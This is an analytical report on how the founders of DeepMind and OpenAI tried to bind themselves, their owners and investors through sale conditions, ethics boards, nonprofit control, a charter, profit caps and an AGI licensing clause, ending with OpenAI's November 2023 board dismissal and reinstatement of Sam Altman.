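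A founder might fear that people will lose control of an AI system, that criminals or governments will misuse one, or that whoever owns the best system will gain too much power. These fears call for overlapping but different limits. A profit cap, set for example at 100 times an investor's stake, helps against concentrated wealth by spreading money more widely. It doesn't directly make a system that has escaped its operators less dangerous, though it might help indirectly by making investors less eager to rush. A committee that can halt a release could act on fears of misuse or of losing control, so its existence doesn't show which fear its designers had in mind. A rule that stops any one person from running the company fits best with a fear of concentrated power, including power held by the founder.

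Anthropic wanted trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. That list suggests several worries, but the Trust's legal form can't show how much each one mattered. The Class F share, through which the founders gave themselves 50.1% of the general vote, is easier to interpret. It fits founders who mostly feared careless rivals or impatient shareholders better than founders who mainly feared power in too few hands, who would have had to make an exception for themselves.

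## What did DeepMind's founders ask of Google, and what did they get?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the human brain can do. When they sold the company to Google in January 2014, they attached two safety conditions to limit Google's power, then spent years trying to get stronger limits.

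DeepMind's founders were talking about the dangers of AI well before the sale. ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), which carries a New York Times investigation based on more than 80 interviews, describes their early links with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher whose followers feared that machines smarter than people might turn on them. Around 2012 Hassabis told Elon Musk that a colony on Mars would not save humanity if superintelligent machines followed it there. Musk had not thought of that, and soon invested in DeepMind. Hassabis was seeking rich backers at the time, so the warning was also a way to attract investment.

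### The sale

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. He changed his mind when large companies began bidding for researchers. In late 2012 Google agreed to pay $44 million for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and two of his students, in an auction that DeepMind had dropped out of early. By the end of that year Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind.

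The founders insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI the company built. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered more money than Google but wouldn't agree to these conditions. Google agreed to them and bought the company. ABS News Service reported that Google offered $650 million, while *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 investigation in *1843* magazine, put the price at $600 million.

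The founders gave up the difference between what Facebook and Google would have paid them. The reporters did not say how large that difference was. Hodson estimated that Hassabis's stock from the deal was worth around £100 million. If Facebook had offered him 50% more, he turned down about £50 million and still became very rich.

The founders may have given up some of that money for reasons other than safety. Google had enormous computing power, it let DeepMind operate as a separate entity, and its chief executive, Larry Page, had wanted to work on AI since early in his career. A founder with no fear of AI might have preferred Google for those reasons. Still, Zuckerberg's refusal suggests that the conditions had substance, because a buyer who thought they were meaningless would have had no reason to reject them.

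The founders also gave up their independence, and it isn't clear that they had to. ABS News Service reports that Hassabis decided he had no choice, but Hodson reports that he didn't need to sell, since DeepMind had plenty of cash and he had sketched out a plan to fund research by designing games. Both could be true if DeepMind had enough money to carry on but not enough to outbid Google for staff. Even so, a founder who cared above all about keeping AGI out of the wrong hands could have accepted slower progress, which Strotz would have called consistent planning, instead of selling to Google and trying to bind it.

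### An ethics board that met once

In the year before the acquisition, Google and DeepMind signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior barristers in London had drafted. It put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might be created, under the control of an Ethics Board. It also barred Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing.

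That may have been optimistic. If a limit takes effect only with AGI, people can dispute whether AGI has arrived, and until then the limit does little about the less capable systems a company can sell. The contract would also have been awkward to enforce. If DeepMind itself held the rights under it, Google owned both sides once the sale closed.

The founders did get a meeting of the ethics board, held on 14 August 2015 in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX. Page came with Google's other founder, Sergey Brin, and its chairman, Eric Schmidt. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, also attended. DeepMind's founders said they were pushing ahead and knew the technology carried serious risks. In a presentation called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming", Suleyman warned about disinformation and lost jobs and argued that Google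 would need to share its wealth with people who could no longer find work. Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page agreed.

The board never met again. One likely reason is that within months Musk and Hoffman were funding OpenAI, which Musk wanted as a counterweight to Google, and DeepMind could hardly keep describing its plans to a rival's backers. This explains why the board lost Musk and Hoffman, but not why nobody replaced them and called another meeting. Google's executives had shown little interest in the founders' worries, and the founders apparently had no way to make them attend again.

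Outsiders couldn't follow any of this because DeepMind would not disclose who sat on the board. In 2019 the company refused to answer Hodson's detailed questions about the agreement, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days. A source told Hodson that all three founders were members. It is unclear whether the panel named in the contract was the same body that had met at SpaceX. If it was, the people with legal control over AGI had by 2019 gone more than three years without meeting.

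Suleyman had meanwhile set up a panel of eminent people from medicine and technology to review DeepMind's work with Britain's health service. One of them, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 over concerns that the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight. According to Hodson's sources, Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director, and Suleyman scoffed. A DeepMind spokesperson had no recollection of this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, argued that it was more radical than Bracken allowed, because its members had no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly. If the sources are right, Suleyman was unwilling to give a panel overseeing his own work the kind of power he wanted a board to have over Google.

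Google took over DeepMind's health unit in November 2018, although Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google's accounts, products or services. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice and said that no contract would move to Google without the partner's consent. Staff could see from the takeover how exposed the rest of the laboratory was to Google's control.

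### The bid for independence

By then the founders had been looking for a better arrangement for some time. In 2015 Google had reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, which could own businesses that were not part of Google. According to Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book on DeepMind, the founders' first idea was for DeepMind to become one of these businesses, with a "3-3-3" board on which DeepMind, Alphabet and independent outsiders would each have three seats.

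No group could have won a vote on such a board alone, so Alphabet's three directors and DeepMind's three would each have needed the outsiders' support to overrule the other side. The plan would therefore have bound the founders as well as Alphabet, while still giving the founders far more say than managers of a wholly owned subsidiary usually have. Its weakness was that Alphabet, if it kept all the shares, could have changed the board later unless the company's rules required somebody else's consent.

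To deal with that problem, the founders next planned to turn DeepMind into what they called a Global Interest Company, using a British legal form, the company limited by guarantee. Such a company has no shareholders. Its members elect the directors and promise to pay a small fixed sum if the company fails. Charities often use the form and write rules that keep any surplus inside the organisation. Nobody could have bought control of DeepMind by buying its shares, and the founders could not have got rich by selling them. But if the founders had picked the members, they would in effect have picked the board.

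A company without shares can't raise money by selling them, and DeepMind was expensive to run. It lost £282 million in 2017, even after billing other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. Mallaby recounts that the founders planned to seek $5 billion in outside pledges, and that Hoffman was willing to put up $1 billion. Five billion dollars would have covered almost fourteen years of losses at the 2017 rate, but the cost of training AI models was about to climb steeply, so the money would probably have run out much sooner.

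Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive in 2015, resisted. When the founders tried to break away in 2017, Google raised the pay and stock awards of the founders and their staff, according to ABS News Service, and they stayed. A source close to DeepMind later told Hodson that Alphabet had also made the founders wait two more years before they could leave with all their money from the sale.

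DeepMind also explored a business that might have given it its own income. bdnews24 (2025) reported that DeepMind had a project to apply AI to financial trading and held exploratory talks with BlackRock before the project disbanded. Staff were surprised that Hassabis didn't make it a priority. A founder who wanted independence above all else would presumably have pushed harder. But the same report describes Hassabis working against other efforts that might have earned Alphabet new revenue, so he may have disliked commercial distractions.

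The founders' position weakened further in December 2019, when Page, their most powerful sympathiser, stepped down and Pichai took over Alphabet as well as Google. Alphabet called off the talks in April 2021. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* describes the commercial conflict as Google wanting to make some money from the researchers it was paying for.

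### Inside Google since 2021

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, he told staff that building AI safely and responsibly would require them to work faster and simplify how they made decisions. He also announced a Scientific Board to oversee research, with members from across the merged organisation, whereas a decade earlier he had wanted independent ethicists. He seems to have had mixed feelings about the merger. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger*, citing The Information, reports that he had considered leaving Google before it happened.

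The ban on military use did not last either. In 2018 Google publicly pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms, but it removed the pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). More than 580 employees signed a letter urging Pichai to reconsider, and some of DeepMind's London staff began a union drive.

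*Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary from July 2026, called the deal a cautionary tale because Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that nothing like it would happen. It is less clear whether Google broke the original terms, since Google could argue that Gemini came from the merged laboratory and not from the company it bought in 2014.

Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from DeepMind over the deal, had tried to stop it from inside. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner describes sending Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways of overseeing military use. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but by Turner's account nothing came of it before Google signed. This is Turner's side of the story, and Hassabis may have argued against the deal in private. But he had less leverage than in 2013, when he could make a similar demand a condition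 of selling DeepMind, because Google now owned the company.

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up the post of chief executive. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that he would become the unit's chairman. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Google's publication of messages to staff from Pichai and Hassabis, gives his new titles as Chair of Google DeepMind and Chief Scientist of Alphabet. He still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, runs the laboratory as a senior vice president and reports to Pichai, and nobody has the title of chief executive. A company's chair usually leads the board that oversees management, but Pichai described Hassabis's role in the laboratory's models and research as advisory.

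Hassabis presented the change as his own decision, writing that AGI felt close and that he wanted time to focus on the big picture. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*, citing Semafor, supports his account. It reports that he had handed over daily operations about a year earlier, found management unfulfilling, and wasn't forced out. Three engineers who spoke to Nolan saw the reshuffle as part of a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

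Later that month Google moved the DeepMind team that tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks into the part of the company that runs lobbying and public policy. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and leave them knowing less about what the Gemini teams were building, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

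### Fear of AI, or a wish to be left alone

The best evidence that DeepMind's founders were sincere is that they did so much of their bargaining in private. The public learned of an ethics board at the time of the sale, but nobody reported the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement until 2019, so the founders probably didn't want it mainly to impress the public. But the promise of independence probably helped them recruit and keep researchers, since many of their staff felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google.

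DeepMind's founders also kept making requests of Google for years after it bought the company in 2014, even though Google paid them well and did not welcome the requests. If they had talked about safety only to get a good deal, they could have stopped after the sale.

Almost everything the founders asked for would also have given them more power. A scientist who had no fear of AI but hated product deadlines might also have wanted a separate company, outside funding and a board that Google didn't control. Hassabis had scientific ambitions, and three people told bdnews24's reporters that he had methodically pursued a Nobel prize as one of DeepMind's business objectives.

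A wish for autonomy explains the founders' seats on the Ethics Board, but not the military ban, which gave them no extra control and ruled out a large customer. It only partly explains a legal form that would have left them with no shares to sell. Founders who wanted only autonomy would probably not have wanted to give outsiders the deciding votes on a 3-3-3 board either. These last three requests are the strongest evidence that the founders were worried about what AI might do, though the military ban is evidence of a fear of misuse rather than of machines escaping human control.

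The founders' decision to stay after Google refused is weak evidence of what they believed about risk, because a worried founder and a greedy one could both have stayed. Google had just raised their pay, and Anthropic's founders later showed that people who distrust a laboratory's direction can leave and start another. But by leaving, DeepMind's founders would have lost whatever influence they still had over their technology, which would have stayed with an owner they distrusted.

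Hassabis probably hadn't lost interest in the danger either. In 2026 he was calling for a standards body within the US government to oversee the leading AI laboratories, presumably including his own. But he and his co-founders had lost the ability to refuse, because Google needed their agreement to buy DeepMind but not to keep it.

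## What did OpenAI's first structure bind its founders and investors to?

Unlike DeepMind's founders, who had to bargain with an owner, OpenAI's founders began in 2015 with no owner and could write any rules their donors would accept. On 25 May that year Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman proposed a laboratory whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, while its researchers earned "startup-like compensation". The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it.

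Altman's early plans emphasized who could release dangerous technology. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes an October 2015 email in which Altman suggested a safety board to hold the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. In November he planned to require, in both the bylaws and researchers' contracts, the board's consent before the release of technology that might compromise humanity's safety. These messages were private, so Altman wasn't trying to impress the public. But he was asking Musk, who already feared AI, for money, so the safety plans also made a good pitch.

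### A charity with a billion-dollar pledge

OpenAI's incorporation papers, filed in December 2015, made it a nonprofit with exclusively charitable purposes and ruled out "the private gain of any person". In *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, Frazier (2025) argues that OpenAI effectively made a contract with Delaware and California to pursue its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In return, it received tax exemption and other advantages. Frazier argues that the two states' attorneys general can enforce this contract.

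Charity law restricts what the people who control a charity can do with its assets. A charity can't pay profits to private owners, but it can still earn them, even through a company it controls, as nonprofit law expert Brunson told Fortune (2026). A founder who wanted to own OpenAI's research would have had to buy it from the charity at a fair price. The law is much less strict about safety. Charitable status alone would not have stopped directors who honestly believed that a risky launch would benefit humanity.

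Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He told Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that he would cover whatever other donors didn't provide. According to an OpenAI blog post reported by Fortune (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, in total roughly a seventh of the pledge.

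The nonprofit form attracted people more successfully than it attracted money. Musk wrote that "the whole point" of the launch announcement was to attract top talent, and its draft text included both an admission that the pay was low and an appeal to believe in the structure. By February 2016 OpenAI was paying its founding team $275,000 a year plus some Y Combinator stock. Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million. The early policy of publishing research also helped recruitment. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, told Musk in January 2016 that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, at least for recruitment.

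A founder with no fear of AI could have wanted all of that, so what the founders wrote to each other about the danger is stronger evidence that they were sincere. In the same email, Sutskever worried that openness might help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe AI that improved very quickly. Musk wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". He was particularly afraid of DeepMind. He told Brockman that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

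### The fight over control in 2017

Doubts about the nonprofit form began before OpenAI launched. In November 2015 Musk suggested that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better. A year later he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that the nonprofit might have been a mistake because it lacked urgency. By July 2017 Brockman and Sutskever agreed with Musk that a nonprofit might no longer be the right form. Sutskever thought AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware, but $10 billion was about seventy times what the nonprofit ever raised.

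The founders spent the next two months negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to hold a majority of the shares. One draft gave him 51.2% and the other three founders about 11% each. He also wanted to appoint four directors at first, while the others would appoint three. He expected his share of the votes to fall to a quarter as the board grew to 16 people.

On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they could not accept this. Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but they feared that he would keep absolute control anyway once the company made real progress. This is the problem Strotz described, except that Brockman and Sutskever were predicting somebody else's change of mind. They reminded Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship" and that all of them feared Demis Hassabis might create one. They argued that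 it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could do the same.

These founders were less confident about themselves than this suggests. The same email is about as close as they came in writing to a Ulysses contract. In it, they offered to give up their equity and make themselves "easily firable" if working with Musk required it. They also admitted that the prospect of money in two or three years had kept them from pressing him about control.

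Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. He also had a financial reason to support it. According to Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, Altman said that the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky disliked the for-profit plan and might give more if OpenAI dropped it, and he mentioned a figure of $100 million.

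Brockman's private notes from that autumn are less flattering. In September he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" After he and Altman had assured Musk in November that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, he wrote that if they turned it into a benefit corporation three months later, "then it was a lie". Fortune reported that a judge quoted the notes in her order sending Musk's case to trial. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accuses Musk of cherry-picking snippets that read differently in context.

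Private notes are better evidence of motive than emails to a donor, though Musk's lawyers had every reason to pick the worst lines. Someone can also want a billion dollars and still be frightened of AI. Brockman appealed to both advantage and safety in a January 2018 email to Musk. He called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and wrote that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit to keep it. He also called for more work on safety, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies".

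Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, and left the board in February 2018 when the other founders declined. A court rejected his later claims that they had betrayed the charity.

### A promise to stop competing

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, which set out the principles that were supposed to guide it until AGI arrived. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI said its primary duty was to humanity and promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it, a commitment that would be very odd in an ordinary company.

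The stated purpose was to prevent a race late in AGI development that left no time for safety precautions. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be that the other project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". For example, if OpenAI trusted a rival's values and the rival had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI should stop competing and help it, whereas at 40% OpenAI could keep competing.

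The founders could have expected to face the trigger within a decade. In July 2017, Sutskever thought that computers might be fast enough for AGI in as little as four years, with the right algorithm following two to four years after that.

OpenAI promised to stop competing and help a trustworthy rival that was close to building AGI, but it kept the power to decide whether a rival was safety-conscious, whether its values were good enough, and how close it was. In 2018 the project most likely to build AGI first was DeepMind, and the founders had spent three years telling each other how much they feared a DeepMind victory. Since they didn't trust DeepMind, a promise to help only trustworthy rivals committed them to little. Nobody outside OpenAI had both the right and a strong reason to insist that it keep the promise. The promise is better evidence that the founders understood the danger of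 a race than that they expected to drop out of one.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) does not repeat the promise, and Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. That is a looser commitment, with no specified trigger and no mention of ceasing to compete.

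### The 2019 partnership, clause by clause

After Musk left, Altman looked for a way to raise investment without giving investors control. The founders had already dropped the idea of an initial coin offering (a public sale of digital tokens), which had worried members of the safety team. By March 2018 Altman was considering letting four or five large companies invest, with returns capped at 50 times their money. A year later OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company called OpenAI LP.

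OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share in the profits but don't manage it. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners. The nonprofit's board therefore controlled the company however much investors put in, and its directors owed their duties to the nonprofit alone. Everyone who invested or took a stake signed an agreement that OpenAI's obligation to the Charter came first, even if that meant losing some or all of their money.

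Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time. The board had eight members in March 2019, so at most three could have had stakes. Only directors without a stake could vote when the interests of the limited partners might conflict with the mission, and OpenAI counted every decision about payouts as such a conflict.

Altman told Musk in August 2018 that he didn't plan to take any equity because he liked being "completely unconflicted". In 2022 he told Musk that he had never had any. He gave up more than the partnership agreement required, since the rules would have let him own a share. But a director without a stake could keep voting on the most sensitive questions. Altman also wrote that he might want equity if OpenAI turned out to be building something valuable that wasn't AGI.

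A large purple box at the top of the 2018 term sheet advised investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. OpenAI might never make a profit, had no obligation to make one, and could reinvest all its cash without paying anything out. Altman later told Musk that the structure also let the board cancel all equity if safety required it. Investors who signed these terms had little basis for complaining that the board had put the mission first, which gave the directors some protection from lawsuits, though not from other kinds of pressure.

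The 100-fold cap on returns covered only the first round of investors. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each partner and expected later caps to be lower, which they were for a while. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* records that Altman described the cap in 2021 as "single digits now", but it also cites a later report that caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would reach about 249-fold after five years.

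The last part of the structure came with Microsoft's $1 billion investment in July 2019. OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them, but the deal did not cover AGI itself. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could choose whether to license any given technology, and would refuse if a licence went against the mission. Microsoft was not among the first-round investors, so the 100-fold cap did not apply to it.

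The AGI exclusion depended on someone being able to tell when AGI had arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the clause changed. According to documents reported by The Information, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 that AGI would exist only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. An extremely dangerous system could therefore still fall under Microsoft's licence if it couldn't generate enough profit. This definition made the exclusion work more like a limit based on investors' returns than the safeguard for humanity it had looked like. The clause ended in April 2026, when the companies made their payments independent of OpenAI's technical progress.

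### At what value does the cap start to bind?

The $10 million stake that TechCrunch used as its example in 2019 would meet the cap at $1 billion, but the company value at which this happens depends on what the company was worth when the investor bought in. Let m be the cap as a multiple, V₀ the company's value just after the investment, and d the fraction of the investor's stake that later share sales dilute away. The cap starts to bind at a company value of

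V* = m·V₀ / (1 − d)

This assumes that the investor's stake is an ordinary proportional share until it reaches the cap, that the investor has received no earlier payouts, and that the company could be sold for its stated value.

Suppose OpenAI was worth $1 billion when the investor put in $10 million for a 1% stake. With no dilution, the stake reaches $1 billion when the company is worth $100 billion. If later investors dilute the stake by half, the company has to reach $200 billion. A starting value of $3 billion would raise those figures to $300 billion and $600 billion.

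Investors valued OpenAI at about $20 billion in October 2022, a fifth of the lowest of these thresholds. By the 2026 trial its valuation had risen above all four, to $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. OpenAI had removed the cap by then. If the cap had stayed, it would have started to matter within about seven years, though it looked very distant when the founders adopted it.

Lower caps on later investors could limit their returns just as early. Someone who invested at a $20 billion valuation with a ninefold cap would reach the cap at a valuation of $180 billion, assuming no dilution.

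### How the structure does on the five questions

The parts of the structure differ a good deal in how much they show about the founders.

| | Nonprofit control | Charter promise | Profit cap | AGI exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at adoption | High for a founder who wanted to own or run the company freely | Low, unless a trusted rival took the lead | Depends on the chance of vast profits | Some of what Microsoft would have paid for full rights |
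| Who could undo it | The directors, within limits set by two attorneys general | OpenAI | The nonprofit's board and the investors | OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Who could enforce it | The board and the attorneys general | Mainly OpenAI's own board | The nonprofit's board | OpenAI |
| Public terms | Mostly | Yes | First-round figure only; others private | Outline only |
| Had it stopped anything? | Yes, when the board dismissed Altman in 2023 | No known case | No | No |

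The cap was weak because it relied on the nonprofit's own board to refuse any loosening. A looser cap would help the investors at the nonprofit's expense, so the investors would never object. OpenAI also wrote in the 2019 announcement that it might update the structure as the world changed, so a founder who read the announcement carefully would have known that the cap could change.

The cap on investors' returns never had much profit to limit. *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* describes a company that was not yet profitable in October 2025, when the cap ended. Until then, the cap could affect investors only by limiting the returns they expected in the future.

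### Was the cap a real sacrifice?

Many people in 2019 thought a 100-fold cap was hardly a cap. Very few investments return that much. The documents give this view some support. The large companies Altman approached in 2018 seemed willing to accept a cap of 50 in exchange for access, according to Zilis, and the next round's potential investors seemed to like the final structure. If investors barely minded the cap, it can't have reduced OpenAI's fundraising much. It cost Altman nothing directly, because he had no stake.

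On the other view, the founders gave up most of what they thought the company might be worth. In the 2019 announcement, they wrote that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than they would owe to investors and employees. Altman said OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that one group of investors should not have it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that most of OpenAI's expected earnings come from profits above $1 trillion. If the capped claims totaled $100 billion and the company paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get $900 billion.

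Both views can be right, because the cap's cost depended on the returns a person expected. Suppose an investor saw a 20% chance of a tenfold return and a 1% chance of a thousandfold one, and otherwise expected to get nothing back. Without a cap, the average return would be 2 + 10 = 12 times the investment. A cap of 100 times the investment cuts this to 2 + 1 = 3, a loss of three-quarters. For a more sceptical investor, who put the chance of the thousandfold return at 0.01%, the average falls only from 2.1 to 2.01, a loss of about 4%.

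OpenAI's founders wrote like the first of these people, both in public and in private, so by their own estimate the cap was probably a large sacrifice in dollars. It was a smaller sacrifice in what they could enjoy, because a person whose stake has grown a hundredfold is already very rich, and another nine hundred times the original stake would change their life much less. An ambitious founder might give that up fairly readily in return for researchers' trust.

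Taken alone, the cap is better evidence that the founders expected AI to be enormously valuable than that they expected it to be catastrophic. OpenAI did later link the cap to catastrophe, writing in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it had capped returns so that it would have no incentive to chase unlimited value and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". But the emails from 2015 to 2018 contain more about who would own AGI than about machines escaping control, and a cap fits the worry about ownership better. The founders' readiness to work under a board that could dismiss them is harder to explain by a wish for money or influence, and the directors eventually used that power.

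## What happened when OpenAI's board used its power in November 2023?

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of the research centre CSET. Altman and Brockman held the other two seats. By Tuesday night Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were set to leave the board.

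### From the dismissal to the return

Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, according to a report by 93.5 The Lloyd on the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In a deposition in October 2025, he said removal had not been feasible until several directors left and most of the rest were not obviously friendly with Altman. The independent directors asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

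On Thursday evening, the directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. Murati warned Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman learned of his removal, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 court documents. The directors then announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which they said had hindered their work (TheWrap, *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*). Brockman resigned within hours.

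On Saturday Altman was already negotiating his return, while Microsoft's lawyers drew up papers for a new subsidiary that could employ him. That weekend the directors also talked to Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would have put those leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, testified that the talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

On Sunday night the directors turned Altman down and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft "together with colleagues" to lead a new research team (Microsoft, 2023).

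By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees, or 97%, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). Sutskever signed too, after apologising publicly for his part in dismissing Altman.

The two sides settled on Tuesday. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat and faced an internal investigation, as Meyer reported in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (2023). Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when the investigation ended.

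### Was safety the reason?

The directors had clearly stopped trusting Altman. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm concluded that the directors' announcement had stated their reasons accurately. Fortune (2026) reported Toner's testimony that there was "no single cause" but a pattern in Altman's behaviour involving his honesty and resistance to oversight. McCauley described "repeated crisis events" in a deposition covered by The Mendocino Voice (2026).

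It is less clear whether Altman deserved the directors' distrust. Toner complained that they had learned from Twitter about ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to Fortune (2024). Altman answered in a court filing that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about the launch itself.

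In a more serious allegation, Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Sutskever made a similar claim about GPT-4 Turbo in his memo. Under questioning, he admitted that he had relied on Murati's account, had not spoken to the lawyer concerned, and didn't know whether the model had gone through the review.

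Microsoft's executives suspected that the dispute was partly personal. Two days after the dismissal, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote in an email that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" (Internal Tech Emails, 2026). But this was Microsoft's best guess, and the company had been told almost nothing.

WilmerHale found that the board's decision to fire Altman did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings (OODA Loop, 2024), and Taylor, who was in charge of the investigation, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. Even so, the finding is consistent with Toner's statements, since she has never pointed to a single dangerous model as the cause.

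But a board can't oversee safety without reliable information. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they couldn't tell how well those processes worked. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert hired by Musk's lawyers, said at the trial that if Altman had released a model without a required safety review and misled people about it, the board could not accept that even if the model proved safe. Most likely, the directors had no particular catastrophe in mind but doubted that they could prevent one under a chief executive they didn't believe.

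### Why a board with full legal power lost

WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. The nonprofit's control of the company gave them the legal right to choose the chief executive, but they lost because almost everyone whose cooperation they needed could go elsewhere.

The employees had a great deal of money at stake. Altman's dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, as Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital intended to buy as much as $1 billion of stock, and perhaps more, according to Heeter and Clark in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. If employees had sold $1 billion of stock, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average. Plans for the sale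 resumed once Altman returned.

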